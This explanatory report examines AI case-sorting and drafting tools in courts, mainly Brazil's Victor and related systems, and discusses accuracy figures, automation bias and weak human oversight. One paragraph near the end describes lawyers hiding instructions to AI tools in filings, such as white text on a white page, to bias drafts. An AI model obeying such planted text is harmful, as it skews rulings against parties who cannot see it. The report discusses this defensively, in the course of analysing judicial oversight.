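# AI tools that sort cases in overloaded courts, and what they show about human oversight

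## How courts sort cases and what overseeing a sorting tool involves

A triage tool is software that classifies, groups, ranks or routes court cases before anyone decides them. Courts and tribunals with very large backlogs have the strongest reason to use one. Assumpção's *A inteligência artificial na gestão do sistema de precedentes no Brasil* reports that more than 80 million cases were pending in Brazil. Courts that adopt these tools usually promise that a person checks the result, and many laws and policies on government software call for such a check. It is much less certain whether a person with a few minutes per case can catch the software's errors.

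### The path of a filing

Busy courts handle new cases in roughly the same order. At intake, staff check that the papers are complete. They classify the case by type of claim and legal subject, then assign it to a judge or a chamber. They may also group it with others that raise the same question, so that one ruling can settle many. Higher courts often then check whether the case is admissible, meaning that it meets the conditions for the court to consider it. Finally, the court decides the case.

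*How the Court works*, published by the European Court of Human Rights, describes how the court sorts applications. A Filtering Section in Strasbourg checks each one against a list of required information and documents. It rejects incomplete applications and directs the others to a single judge, a committee of three judges or a larger chamber. The court uses seven priority categories, from urgent cases about vulnerable people down to clearly inadmissible ones. Where many applications stem from one structural problem in a country, the court can choose a pilot case and use it to deal with that problem.

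Judges did little of this sorting even before AI. *The bureaucratic court?*, Tickell's doctoral thesis on Strasbourg practice up to about 2014, describes how a staff lawyer who knew the language and law of the country concerned read each application and provisionally chose the type of judicial panel for it, without a judge taking part. Junior lawyers on short contracts did most of the work, and unpaid interns drafted arguments for rejection, some from their second day.

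Other courts also rely on juniors to sort cases. In Colombia, judges' offices at the Constitutional Court first review tutela files (a tutela is a court action for the quick protection of fundamental rights) and suggest some for selection in short notes, according to the *ABCDE de la Accion de Tutela*, a guide from the country's judiciary, the Rama Judicial. In a recruiting letter, one judge's office invited law students to do this work unpaid as part of their degree (Corte Constitucional, 2025). At the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, junior judges called *auditeurs* directed appeals to the right chamber until software took over part of the job, according to *Réponses à Madame Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie et Monsieur Christophe-André Frassa* (2024), from the judges' union Union syndicale des magistrats. A triage tool therefore tends to replace the work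 of clerks and trainees, so a fair test compares its errors with theirs.

### Three kinds of software

Software can sort cases only if they are in digital form. In Brazil, litigants file 99.6% of new cases digitally, according to a national judicial council figure cited in *Do Malhete ao Codigo* (2025).

A classifier is a model that assigns a document or case to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually build one by collecting documents that people have already labelled and adjusting the model until its labels match the human ones. They built the French court's routing tool from 200,000 past briefs. Simpler tools apply rules that a person wrote. A working group of Britain's Administrative Justice Council had both kinds in mind when it suggested, according to the Law Gazette, that software could check whether a case meets eligibility criteria, flag missing evidence and propose a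 type of hearing.

Clustering groups cases by similarity, with no categories fixed in advance. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists, and then groups the texts whose lists are closest. *Brazil* (2025), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, describes one such system, ATHOS, at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice. It looks for appeals that raise the same legal issue before the court assigns them to judges. Errors are harder to define than with a classifier because there is no list of right answers to compare with. Someone has to read the group and judge whether one ruling would fit every case in it.

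Generative AI models write text, such as case summaries or draft decisions. APOIA, a system available to courts across Brazil, summarises files and drafts reports. A summary written by such a model can leave out a crucial fact or include something that is not in the file.

These families of tools overlap in practice. France's Cour de cassation has worked on similarity search, automatic summaries and keyword classification in a single project on conflicting rulings. A generative model can also work as a classifier if its users ask it a yes-or-no question about each file.

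### Counting the errors

Assessments of sorting tools commonly use four terms. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool labels correctly. Recall is the share of cases belonging to a category that the tool finds. A miss is a case that the tool leaves out of the category it belongs to, and a false alarm is a case that the tool wrongly puts in a category.

Accuracy and recall can differ widely, as a study of real court decisions shows. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the papers justify one. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined a random sample of 92 such requests filed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County by companies that buy unpaid debts. The court had rejected none of them on the grounds that the researchers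 checked. Six had fatal defects, such as an expired time limit, that should have blocked judgment altogether. No AI was involved, but accuracy and recall are calculated the same way for human sorters. The table compares the court's record on those fatal defects with that of an invented tool that flags ten cases, five of them correctly.

| | Court's actual review | Invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defective cases found | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
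| Misses | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 86 of 92 (93%) | 86 of 92 (93%) |
| Recall | 0% | 83% |

Both reach 93% accuracy, even though one of them found nothing. This happens whenever the category that matters is rare, as urgent or defective cases generally are. The two kinds of error also affect different people in different ways. A staff member can spot and correct a false alarm after a few minutes of reading, but a miss stays in the pile with the sound cases, and in Los Angeles it could end with money taken from someone's wages.

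### Why sorting matters if it decides nothing

Sorting a case does not formally decide it. Brazil's judicial rules class case-management tools as low risk if a human oversees them and they do not replace human judgment. In *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), Barboza and Buss (2026) object that these rules leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled.

Tickell found that even before AI, an application's fate at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg usually matched the track that staff had chosen for it. If staff marked it for a single judge, it reached that judge as presumptively inadmissible. From 2002, the judges deciding on admissibility no longer received the underlying file. They got a note, typically one or two short paragraphs on what was wrong with the case, and the notes came in batches that could run to dozens or even hundreds. Single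 judges nominally took 81,700 decisions this way in 2012.

The match between track and outcome does not prove that the track caused the outcome, since competent staff who sorted cases correctly would produce the same match. But the track did determine what the judge had to read. Priority categories determine when a judge reads a case, which can be most of what an applicant in danger cares about. Grouping determines which other cases the judge reads alongside it. A judge who reads a case as the last of forty similar appeals tends to notice what it shares with the others, and can easily overlook a fact that sets it apart.

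### Ways to oversee a sorting tool

Human oversight can take quite different forms, and policies tend to require it without specifying which. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input, though none of the seven defines it precisely. The restrictions on "solely" automated decisions may not apply to a triage tool, because a judge still signs the final decision.

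The most obvious form of oversight is to have a person approve each suggestion before it takes effect, which specialists call keeping a human "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

An arrangement that takes less staff time is to have people review only exceptions, meaning cases that the software marks as doubtful or that break some pattern. The human is then "on the loop". How well this works depends on what counts as an exception. If the software mislabels a case with high confidence, it doesn't flag the case, and nobody reviews it.

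Random audits fill part of that gap. Reviewers draw cases at random, including ones the tool did not flag, and redo the work in full. This is the most direct way to estimate how many cases a tool misses, and it gives useful figures to managers who are "over the loop", meaning that they set goals and watch overall performance. The Los Angeles researchers ran what amounts to such an audit on the court's human reviewers. Law students checked 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Three students reviewed each case separately, and the majority decided each point. They found that 4% of the cases had fatal defects, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% had errors that called for amended papers. However, an audit does not help people whose cases fall outside the sample.

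Courts can also leave it to the parties to find errors, through appeals or a right to ask for human review. Green objects that this puts the burden on individuals after the harm is done, and that many lack the means or knowledge to act. The objection is especially strong in debt collection, where defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6% of cases. Sorting makes this harder, because people can hardly contest a label they have never seen. The Strasbourg court did not tell applicants which track staff had chosen for them, and its rejection letter was a template with a stock paragraph of reasons.

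Finally, in outside inspection, people who do not run the tool examine it. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that adoption depend on public review and approval. Inspectors can ask whether a court should be using a tool at all, a question that does not come up for a clerk approving suggestions one by one.

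### The right to override and its use

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green distinguishes two kinds of error that it produces. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example when a clerk passes over an urgent case that the tool did not mark. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a clerk confirms a label that the first page of the file contradicts. People can also distrust software that is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure, both normal in a crowded court, may lead to over-reliance.

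An override is a human decision that differs from the tool's suggestion. Nearly every court that uses triage software lets somebody override it, but that is little evidence of how often anyone does. Strasbourg's single judges had a comparable right over their staff's proposals. They could query a note by telephone or email and send the case to a larger panel if they still disagreed. They disagreed in at most 1% of cases. Tickell roughly estimates that judges spent just under six minutes on each application.

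Tickell acknowledges two possible explanations for that 1%. The staff may have nearly always been right, or the notes may have given judges no grounds to disagree, since they set out only reasons to reject. Other courts handle this step differently. Assistants at the UK Supreme Court summarise requests to appeal without suggesting an outcome, and the justices also receive the papers. Clerks at the US Supreme Court do recommend an outcome, but their memos typically give arguments on both sides and go to all nine justices.

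An override rate cannot show which of the two readings is right without a separate count of errors. Such a count exists for Los Angeles, where there were no rejections in 92 cases, although at least six rejections were warranted. Tickell reports no comparable audit for Strasbourg. A high override rate is not necessarily good either, because people may be overriding suggestions they should have accepted. Green cites US judges who often overrode risk-scoring software to detain defendants it had recommended for release.

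### What checking costs

All of these arrangements share the difficulty that a tool saves time only if people do not redo its work. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, or about 2,000 hours for 30,000 requests. The law students who audited the court took 14.1 minutes per case, and at that pace 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours. Trained attorneys would presumably work faster than students, but a court with close to that much time to spare would have less need of a tool.

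People can check a tool's work and still save some time when checking an answer is quicker than finding it. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that assesses whether a case file meets each legal requirement and quotes the passages that support its answer. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant spent about 26% less time on each requirement and were roughly five percentage points more accurate. They saved the most time, around 30%, on requirements that involved searching many pages for a date, a balance or an address. The saving was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when they had to judge whether the plaintiff had shown an unbroken chain of ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

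Sorting is harder to check than a quoted date. The software points to the page a date came from, so a reader can confirm it in seconds. But when a tool leaves a case out of a category, it gives no passage to look up. To be sure that nothing in the file puts the case in that category, a reader has to go through all of it, and the Los Angeles files averaged 55 pages.

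## Brazil's Supreme Court: matching appeals to settled legal questions

Brazil's Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, issued 115,563 opinions in 2024, while the Supreme Court of the United States issued 60, according to *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026). These figures overstate the difference in workload, because a single Brazilian justice can dispose of an appeal with a short standard ruling. Still, if the eleven justices had divided the work equally, each would have issued about 42 opinions per working day. At that pace, they depend on staff to sort and prepare the cases, and a classifier called Victor has helped the staff since 2018.

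### One answer for many appeals

Much of the court's caseload consists of extraordinary appeals, in which the losing party argues that a ruling violates the constitution. The three types of filing Victor handles made up about 79% of the more than 700,000 cases that reached the court between 2014 and 2025.

A 2004 constitutional amendment gave the court a way to handle such appeals in bulk. The appellant now has to show that the constitutional question matters beyond the dispute, for economic, political, social or legal reasons. Brazilian law calls this general repercussion, and the court can turn a question away for lack of it only if two-thirds of the justices agree. Each question the court accepts becomes a numbered general repercussion theme, and the court's answer governs all similar cases.

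Once a theme exists, the court can return further appeals on the same question to the courts they came from. Those courts apply the answer or, if the justices have not ruled yet, wait for it. Depieri and Meier, in *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, cite a court manager's estimate that in 2019 the court sent back about half of roughly 72,000 extraordinary appeals, and that half of those, or about 18,000, were sent back because of general repercussion.

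There are too many themes for anyone to do this matching from memory. Miranda (2025), in *Admissibilidade do recurso extraordinário no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, puts the number at more than 1,400, and the law firm BMA counts 16 new ones in the first half of 2026. Miranda worked at the court from 2018 to 2022 on a project to speed up the sorting without AI. Staff fill in forms, with one team looking for formal defects and another for a matching theme. The form system then uses their answers to pick a standard draft ruling, which the court president's team reviews. The court introduced these forms in the same years as Victor, so it is hard to say how much time Victor alone has saved.

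### From scanned page to suggested theme

The court and the University of Brasília began work on Victor in 2017, and the court announced the start of operations in August 2018. They named it after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice of the 1960s who organised the court's settled case law into short numbered statements. Depieri and Meier describe four steps, which together take about five seconds.

The software first converts images into text, because many appeals are scans. They arrive from courts all over Brazil, which use different electronic systems. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018), a technical paper on the project's data, mentions handwritten notes, stamps and stains on the pages. One PDF may hold several documents, so the software then finds where each begins and ends and saves them separately.

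A classifier then assigns each document to one of six categories. Five are for the papers that matter most: the appeal itself, an appeal against a lower court's refusal to send a case up, a trial judgment, an appellate decision and an administrative order. The sixth, "others", is for everything else. Four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand, and the developers used 70% of them for training the classifier, 20% for adjusting it and 10% for the final test.

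In the last step, a second model compares the text of the appeal with the themes that come up most often (27 at launch) and suggests a matching theme to a clerk. According to Depieri and Meier, the training data consisted of about 22,000 extraordinary appeals from 2014 to 2017.

Each step depends on the one before. If a stained page turns into garbled text, the classifier may mislabel the document, and the theme model may work from the wrong document. A clerk who sees only the suggested theme cannot easily tell that the error began with the scan.

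In written answers to Coelho (2025), in *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, the court says that Victor proposes a theme as soon as an appeal enters the court's electronic system, and that an analyst has to check whether the theme fits. The court adds that Victor never assigns a theme without staff supervision. In 2018, the legal news site JOTA had reported that Victor would go further and automatically return appeals to lower courts, perhaps 10,000 a year.

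### Where the performance figures come from

Several figures about Victor circulate widely. Depieri and Meier trace the 94.13% and the 44 minutes to court publications, and Belli and colleagues do the same for the 95% and the 22,000 hours. Coelho obtained the most recent figure directly from the court.

| Figure | What it describes | Court source |
|---|---|---|
| 94.13% | Accuracy in labelling document types | Management report for 2018 |
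| 95% | Accuracy in matching appeals to themes | News release, August 2018 |
| About 22,000 hours per half-year | Staff time saved | News release, August 2018 |
| 44 minutes | Time an employee needs for labelling that takes the software about 4 seconds | News item, April 2021 |
| About 90% | Correct suggestions on the most frequent themes | Written answers, June 2025 |

All five come from the court, which commissioned the tool and runs it.

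The 94.13% figure applies to single documents, not whole appeals. The 2018 technical paper breaks down 682 documents by type, about the size of its test portion. Labeling 642 of them correctly would give 94.13%, which may be how the court got its number, although about one in fifteen percentages with two decimal places would match some whole number out of 682 by chance. Of the 682 documents, 280 fall under "others", so software that put every document in that category would score 41%.

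Errors on single documents also add up over a file. *Computational Law* (2025) describes a research dataset from the project that contains 628,820 documents from 44,855 cases, or about 14 per case. If five documents in a file matter and errors on them are independent, then at 94.13% accuracy per document the software would label all five correctly in about 74% of files.

The court published the 22,000-hour figure when it announced that Victor was starting work, so nobody could have measured a half-year's saving by then. The figure appears to come from multiplying 30,000 appeals by 44 minutes each, which gives exactly 22,000 hours. If so, it doesn't account for the clerk's check, which would take 5,000 of those hours at ten minutes per appeal. Coelho also questions the claimed efficiency, because people still have to confirm each match and the court now needs technical staff as well as lawyers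 to run the process.

The 95% appeared in the same announcement and presumably comes from tests before regular use. The 90% from 2025 is lower, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The court told Coelho that the rate varies by theme and that users with legal expertise judge the results. It did not say whether 90% is the share of Victor's suggestions that are right or the share of a theme's appeals that Victor finds. If "right" means that the user agreed, automation bias would raise the figure.

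### Rare themes

Accuracy can hide misses here, as it did with the Los Angeles default judgments. Suppose 10,000 appeals arrive and 200 of them belong to a rare theme. A tool that never suggests this theme but makes no other mistakes is right about 9,800 appeals, so it is 98% accurate even though its recall for the theme is zero. A tool that finds 180 of the 200 but wrongly suggests the theme for 480 others is only 95% accurate, but anyone looking for those 200 appeals would much prefer it.

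Victor works much like this. The court told Coelho that the software automatically switches off themes that seldom come up and makes no suggestions for them. Its recall for those themes is therefore zero, which the 90% figure does not reflect because it covers only the busiest themes. The court has not published a list of the themes that are off. JOTA estimated in 2018 that the 27 original themes accounted for only about one in eight extraordinary appeals.

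Switching rare themes off makes technical sense because a classifier needs examples to learn from. *GLARE* (2024), a research project on a different kind of appeal in Brazil, collected 7,967 appeals that a human expert had matched to 190 themes. That is an average of about 42 appeals per theme, but the spread was uneven and some themes had fewer. A model trained on only a handful of examples would probably produce many false alarms and waste the clerks' time.

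Coelho fears that an appeal on a switched-off theme might escape the general repercussion check altogether. That seems too pessimistic if staff follow the procedure the court describes, because the analyst has to compare each new appeal with the existing themes. When Victor suggests nothing, the analyst does this manually, and a missed suggestion does less harm than it would in a system where software made the final decision. The danger is that an analyst who gets useful suggestions all day may, out of habit, begin to take a blank field as a sign that no theme applies, which would be an error of omission in Green's sense.

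Human sorting can also look accurate when nearly all cases have the same outcome. Miranda reports that when parties appealed against a lower court's refusal to send their case up, the justices upheld the refusal in 99.4% of the appeals analysed. Someone who recommended rejecting every appeal without reading any would have matched almost every outcome, but would have missed the 0.6% of appeals that the check exists to catch.

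### "Which issue, if any?" becomes "is it issue X?"

Belli and colleagues describe how such tools change the checker's job. Before, a clerk had to work out which of the court's legal issues, if any, an appeal depended on. Now the tool suggests an issue, and the clerk usually has to decide only whether the appeal depends on it. Belli and colleagues consider this a much simpler question and one that people are well suited to answer.

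Checking a suggested theme is surely simpler than finding one. The clerk compares one appeal with one theme and can quickly spot a bad mismatch, such as a tax theme on an appeal about teachers' pay. Law students in the Los Angeles experiment also worked faster and somewhat more accurately when software gave them an answer to confirm.

But a clerk who checks whether the suggested theme fits may never ask whether another fits better, and with more than 1,400 themes, some are bound to resemble each other. The suggestion can also anchor the clerk's judgment. Belli and colleagues raise that worry about MARIA, the court's text-generating tool, and cite research on how a suggested number pulls people's judgments towards it. A suggested theme may well have the same effect, though perhaps less strongly than a drafted text.

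The wording of the court's answers can also cause problems. Coelho takes an example from the legal scholar Fausto Santos de Morais, about a ruling that allowed animal sacrifice in religions of African origin. Most of the justices took into account that the animals did not suffer and that worshippers ate the meat, but neither fact appears in the court's recorded one-sentence answer. Someone who compares a new case with that sentence could conclude in good faith that it fits, even if both facts were missing. People made this mistake, but a tool that matches appeals by their text can repeat it on a large scale.

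In the process that Miranda describes, once the clerk says yes, the completed form leads to a standard draft, which the president's team reviews. This review can catch a wrong theme if the reviewers go back to the appeal, but not if they mainly check the draft against the form, because the two will match even when the theme is wrong.

The yes-or-no question helps clerks catch plainly wrong suggestions, but it makes them search less thoroughly for themes that Victor didn't suggest. The court could measure the second effect with little effort by hiding Victor's suggestion on a random sample of appeals, having clerks find the theme unaided, and comparing their answers with the suggestions, which the court says it stores.

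An override rate would also be more informative at this court than in Strasbourg, if the 90% accuracy figure comes from a sound and independent count. Of 1,000 suggestions, about 100 would be wrong. Clerks who caught all of these and rejected nothing else would override 10%. If they overrode only 2%, at least 80 wrong suggestions would have gone through.

### VitorIA and new themes

Victor can only match an appeal to a question that the court has already taken up. In May 2023 the court launched VitorIA, which its own AI staff built to find recurring questions that have no theme yet. It uses clustering, so it doesn't need a list of themes. Staff used to look for groups of similar cases by hand. The head of the court's AI unit at the time said one aim was to prevent similar cases from ending differently.

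The court reports results for VitorIA, but not for Victor, in its annual management reports. Depieri and Meier found that the tool helped identify four new themes in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Several concerned taxes or municipal teachers' salaries, and others concerned health insurance and the state's responsibility for exposure to toxic chemicals.

These counts show that the tool produces groups that justices find worth acting on. They do not show how many groups staff reviewed and rejected, or how many of the 23 themes people would have noticed without the tool. "Helped identify" is also loose, because it would cover both a group that a clerk already suspected and one that nobody expected.

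The human check on VitorIA is nonetheless much stronger than the one on Victor. A group becomes a theme only after the justices consider the question, and a poor suggestion wastes some staff reading time at most. The stakes are also higher, because a new theme can hold up or settle cases across the country. The justices' vote decides only whether the question deserves an answer, so someone still has to check that each case in the group raises it. No one votes on the groups that VitorIA fails to form.

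### What the court does not publish

The latest detailed account of Victor comes from answers that Coelho received on 11 June 2025, more than a month after first sending the questions. By then the tool was fully in operation and the University of Brasília no longer worked on it. That November, Macedo (2025), in *A revolução do DeepSeek para os grandes modelos de linguagem*, still counted Victor and VitorIA among the court's tools and listed the lack of fully transparent data governance as an open problem. Belli and colleagues suspect that the court releases less about its newer work because it now develops these systems itself, without academics who publish papers.

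Coelho asked whether the court regularly reports Victor's gains and failings to the public. It does not, and the court said this was because the tool only makes suggestions, which analysts and technicians supervise. It said it takes the same approach to all its AI systems. This reason is weak, and Coelho asks who controls the controller. If supervision makes the tool safe, the public needs evidence about the supervision, especially how often analysts reject a suggestion and how often they should have.

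Depieri and Meier also could find no public data on how the court has updated Victor since the early years. A model trained only on appeals filed in 2017 could not have learned a theme that the court created in 2022, so the court must have updated Victor if it now suggests newer themes. Coelho writes that staff teach it new themes from time to time, but gives no dates or numbers. The court says that new functions can be added when the units using the tool want them, but this does not show how old the training data are.

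The number of appeals Victor has affected is also not public. Depieri and Meier add that lawyers have no information on whether the tool assessed their case. An appellant whose case goes back to a lower court under a certain theme can dispute the theme, but does not learn whether a clerk chose it or accepted Victor's suggestion. This may matter little to the appellant, because the error is the same either way, but it matters more for finding patterns. A single appellant sees only one mistake, whereas lawyers who knew which appeals Victor had handled could notice if it kept confusing the same two themes.

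Outsiders could examine Victor if the court let them. The court told Coelho that it keeps Victor's past suggestions and can open the code for an audit if its senior management orders one. Coelho objects that nobody outside the court knows who holds these records or for how long. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, has rules that call for continuous validation of court AI, so the records could be used for that as well as for research.

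The court has been more open about another classifier, RAFA 2030, which labels cases by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The court runs a website that explains how RAFA works and shows current statistics, and Depieri and Meier recommend the site as a model for other courts. RAFA's labels have no obvious effect on the outcome of a case, whereas Victor's can help send an appeal back to the court it came from.

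### Athos and Sócrates at the Superior Court of Justice

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice is the final authority on federal law outside the constitution, and it also receives large numbers of repetitive appeals. Its tool Athos groups appeals by legal issue, so it is closer to VitorIA than to Victor. Miranda cites a 2018 master's thesis by Martins that argued for such grouping at this court. Martins argued that including appeals the court has already decided would also help staff find the relevant precedent. Martins expected faster work and more consistent outcomes, but this was a hypothesis about the method, not a measurement of Athos in use.

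Coelho describes Sócrates as a tool that uses information from an appeal and the challenged ruling to present the applicable legislation and case law and suggest a draft. A judge or assistant who receives the law and a draft has more to check than a Supreme Court clerk who receives a theme number. They need to ask whether the tool cited the right law, whether the draft applies it properly and whether either leaves something out. Coelho's description does not include an error rate or a count of rejected drafts.

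The court has some oversight at the top. The STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026) records that three of the court's justices sit on a commission for information technology and AI, and that the head of the court's AI office attended its meeting on 13 May 2026. Such a body is "over the loop", meaning that it supervises the system as a whole and does not check individual groupings.

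Backlog figures are a poor substitute for a test of the tools. BMA reports that the number of cases awaiting a first judgment fell by 49%, from 140,723 to 71,756. It also reports that a programme begun in October 2024 brought in judges from lower courts to work temporarily in the justices' offices. There were 208 of these judges by 2026, and their contribution would have to be subtracted before any of the fall could be credited to Athos or Sócrates.

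## Brazil's text-generating tools and the judge who issued 969 decisions in a month

A clerk checking Victor's output compares one appeal with one suggested theme. Since late 2024, Brazil's highest courts and several others have also brought in generative AI, which produces pages of prose to check. A draft can get the facts, the law or the outcome wrong, or leave something out, and when the writing is fluent the checker has few hints about where to look.

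### From labels to drafts

The Supreme Court launched MARIA, its first generative tool, on 16 December 2024. According to Depieri and Meier, MARIA condenses the justices' votes into the official summary of a ruling, summarises the facts of a case for the justices, and answers the set questions staff start with when they study a given type of case. This last use is close to sorting, since the answers can affect what staff do with the case next. The court's president said that MARIA would soon also write reports and find related case law.

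The president also promised that staff would always check what MARIA wrote, but Depieri and Meier found no clear guidelines for these checks. To check a summary of the votes for omissions, a clerk has to read the votes, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Omissions here can also outlast the case, as with the court's one-sentence answer on animal sacrifice, which people, not MARIA, wrote.

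The Superior Court of Justice also has a text-generating tool, STJ Logos, which the University of Oxford lists among the AI systems in Brazil's justice sector. Athos already groups appeals at that court, so the same appeal may pass through both tools. In June 2025 the state court of Rio Grande do Sul announced an AI agent that drafts decisions. APOIA, the tool open to courts across the country, comes from the National Council of Justice (CNJ).

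Judges want such help because they have so many cases. Brazil has about 18,000 judges, and in 2023 there were 7,210 cases for each of them, according to the CNJ's *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025). A judge who works 1,800 hours a year could give each case about 15 minutes. In a survey that Depieri and Meier cite, 27% of judges and 31.4% of court staff had used generative AI for work, mostly commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than official tools. Nearly two-thirds of those users had created text with it. Judges' use has since risen sharply, according to Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026).

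### A hundred drafts a day

Galileu, a text-generating tool at the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul, drafts final rulings on the merits of cases. The court counted 1,954 drafts in April 2025, or about 108 per working day. Depieri and Meier doubt that people properly check all of them.

Whether they are right depends partly on how many judges share the drafts, which is not clear from the total. Suppose hearings and other work leave each judge four hours a day to read and correct drafts. If 50 judges use Galileu, each receives about two drafts a day and can spend nearly two hours on each. With 20 judges, each draft would get 44 minutes, and with five it would get only 11. The law students in Los Angeles needed more than 11 minutes even for cases in which no defendant had responded, and a disputed labour claim with witnesses on both sides would surely take longer.

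The total also doesn't show what judges did with the drafts. The court could count how many they signed unchanged, edited or discarded, but an override is harder to define for a text than for a label. A judge may rewrite half the sentences for style without correcting a wrong outcome, or reverse the outcome by changing only "granted" to "denied". A useful count would separate changes to the outcome, the facts and the cited law from changes to the wording.

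### The judge in Balsas

From January to July 2024, a state judge in Balsas, in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, issued an average of 80 decisions a month. In August the judge issued 969 final decisions on the merits. The rise aroused suspicion, and in October the CNJ opened an investigation.

The inspectors then found that some decisions cited case law that does not exist. This is a typical error of generative AI, which can produce plausible citations to rulings that were never made. Other decisions were generic and did not address the specifics of the case. Depieri and Meier consider this strong evidence that the judge misused generative AI and decided cases without considering the parties' evidence and arguments.

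August 2024 had 22 working days, so the judge who issued 969 decisions that month averaged 44 a day. If the judge had four hours a day for them, the time available for each decision fell from about 66 minutes to about five.

The pace alone would not prove the work was bad. Brazil's Supreme Court justices average almost as many opinions a day, and Strasbourg's single judges spent about as little time on each application. But those judges relied on staff who had prepared the cases, and many of their rulings were short and standard. A trial judge could also have a good reason to close hundreds of nearly identical claims in one month. Inspectors had to read the decisions to learn that this had not happened in Balsas.

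The investigation was still open when Depieri and Meier wrote about it in 2025. Castro (2026), in *IA no Judiciário*, reports that the judge was eventually removed from duty (*afastado*) after the inspectors found serious errors. The Portuguese word can mean either a suspension during proceedings or a lasting removal, and Castro mentions no final penalty.

Removing the judge does not in itself correct any of the 969 decisions. A person who lost because of an invented precedent would normally still have to notice that the precedent did not exist and then challenge the ruling.

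### What output figures can catch

Monthly decision totals are easy to collect, and in this case they led to an investigation within about two months. They are good for spotting a sudden change in a judge's output. A fixed limit for all courts would be less useful, because a total that is alarming in a small-town trial court is normal at the Supreme Court.

Slower changes are easier to miss. If the judge in Balsas had gone from 80 decisions a month to 120, a supervisor might well have put it down to hard work.

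Monthly totals don't help identify a judge who approves poor drafts at a normal pace. A judge might still sign 80 decisions a month but no longer read the drafts. If one draft in ten cited an invented precedent, eight bad rulings would go out every month. An inspector who picked 20 of the 80 decisions at random and looked up every citation would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Software could check citations against court databases, but it would miss real precedents that are irrelevant to the case. Generic reasoning takes longer to detect, because a paragraph that would fit any claim looks normal until someone compares it with the case file.

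Figures for a whole office can also make problems look like success. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed an assistant to a state trial judge who encourages the use of AI. The assistant said that AI had sharply increased a colleague's output but had also introduced errors, and that their superior was not reviewing the work carefully.

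Usage records could help inspectors decide which decisions to read. The state court of Minas Gerais has its own drafting tool, which records who used it, in which case and with what instructions. However, an assistant in another part of that state told Galf that their office still used private tools such as ChatGPT without reporting it, so the official records would show little of that office's AI use.

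### How judges say they check drafts

The judges Galf interviewed use AI at different points in their work. Guilherme Madeira Dezem, of the São Paulo state court, reads the case and decides it before asking the chatbot Claude for a draft based on one of his earlier texts. He then reviews the draft. He opposes discussing the merits with an AI before deciding, because he thinks it biases the judge.

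Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, also a judge in São Paulo, moved to a civil court in 2025 and says he would not have done so without AI, given the volume and repetition of the work. His team uses Google's Gemini with a long instruction, which he has refined over time, listing the points to examine in different types of case and the legal positions he usually takes. In complex cases, he analyses the file first and then works through it with the AI, usually steering it. In repetitive ones, he sometimes enters only the general instruction, and he and his staff then check the result against the file. He says this is not blind delegation and that he constantly reminds his staff to check everything.

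Madeira Dezem's method gives stronger protection, because the draft cannot influence a decision he has already made. It also saves less time, since he still has to read the case. When Corcioli lets the AI go first, he saves some of the reading, but he and his staff start from an answer, much like a clerk who starts from Victor's suggested theme. His method is riskiest in repetitive cases, where a reader who expects nothing unusual can easily miss an unusual fact.

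Deciding the case before reading the AI draft can also help a judge detect a newer kind of manipulation. Lawyers have hidden instructions to AI tools in their filings, for example in white text on a white page, hoping for a favourable result. A judge who compares the draft with the visible pages may notice only that it leans towards one side, while a judge who has already decided the case can compare it with their own conclusion.

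Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, near São Paulo, encourages her staff to avoid AI and asks them to tell her when they use it. She knows the weaknesses of each person who drafts for her, so she knows what to check, but an AI text can seem good and still contain something invented. She acknowledges that her court handles fewer cases than courts with repetitive claims, so it has more time for what she calls artisanal work.

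The judges are describing their own habits, and they don't say how many errors they caught. Published mistakes show that some texts get through with little reading. The assistant who described the careless colleague also found a judgment that named witnesses who weren't part of the case. The office corrected it only after one of the parties questioned it. In September 2026, a court order in Santa Catarina was published with the instructions to the AI still in it, according to O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026). Someone who knew nothing about the case could have spotted that mistake by reading the order before it was published.

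### A warning about possible errors

On 25 March 2025, a judge in Brazil's Federal District issued a judgment with a notice stating that AI had helped write the decision and that a human had reviewed all the AI-generated content. The notice added that, because the technology was at an early stage, it was "not possible to completely rule out the occurrence of errors".

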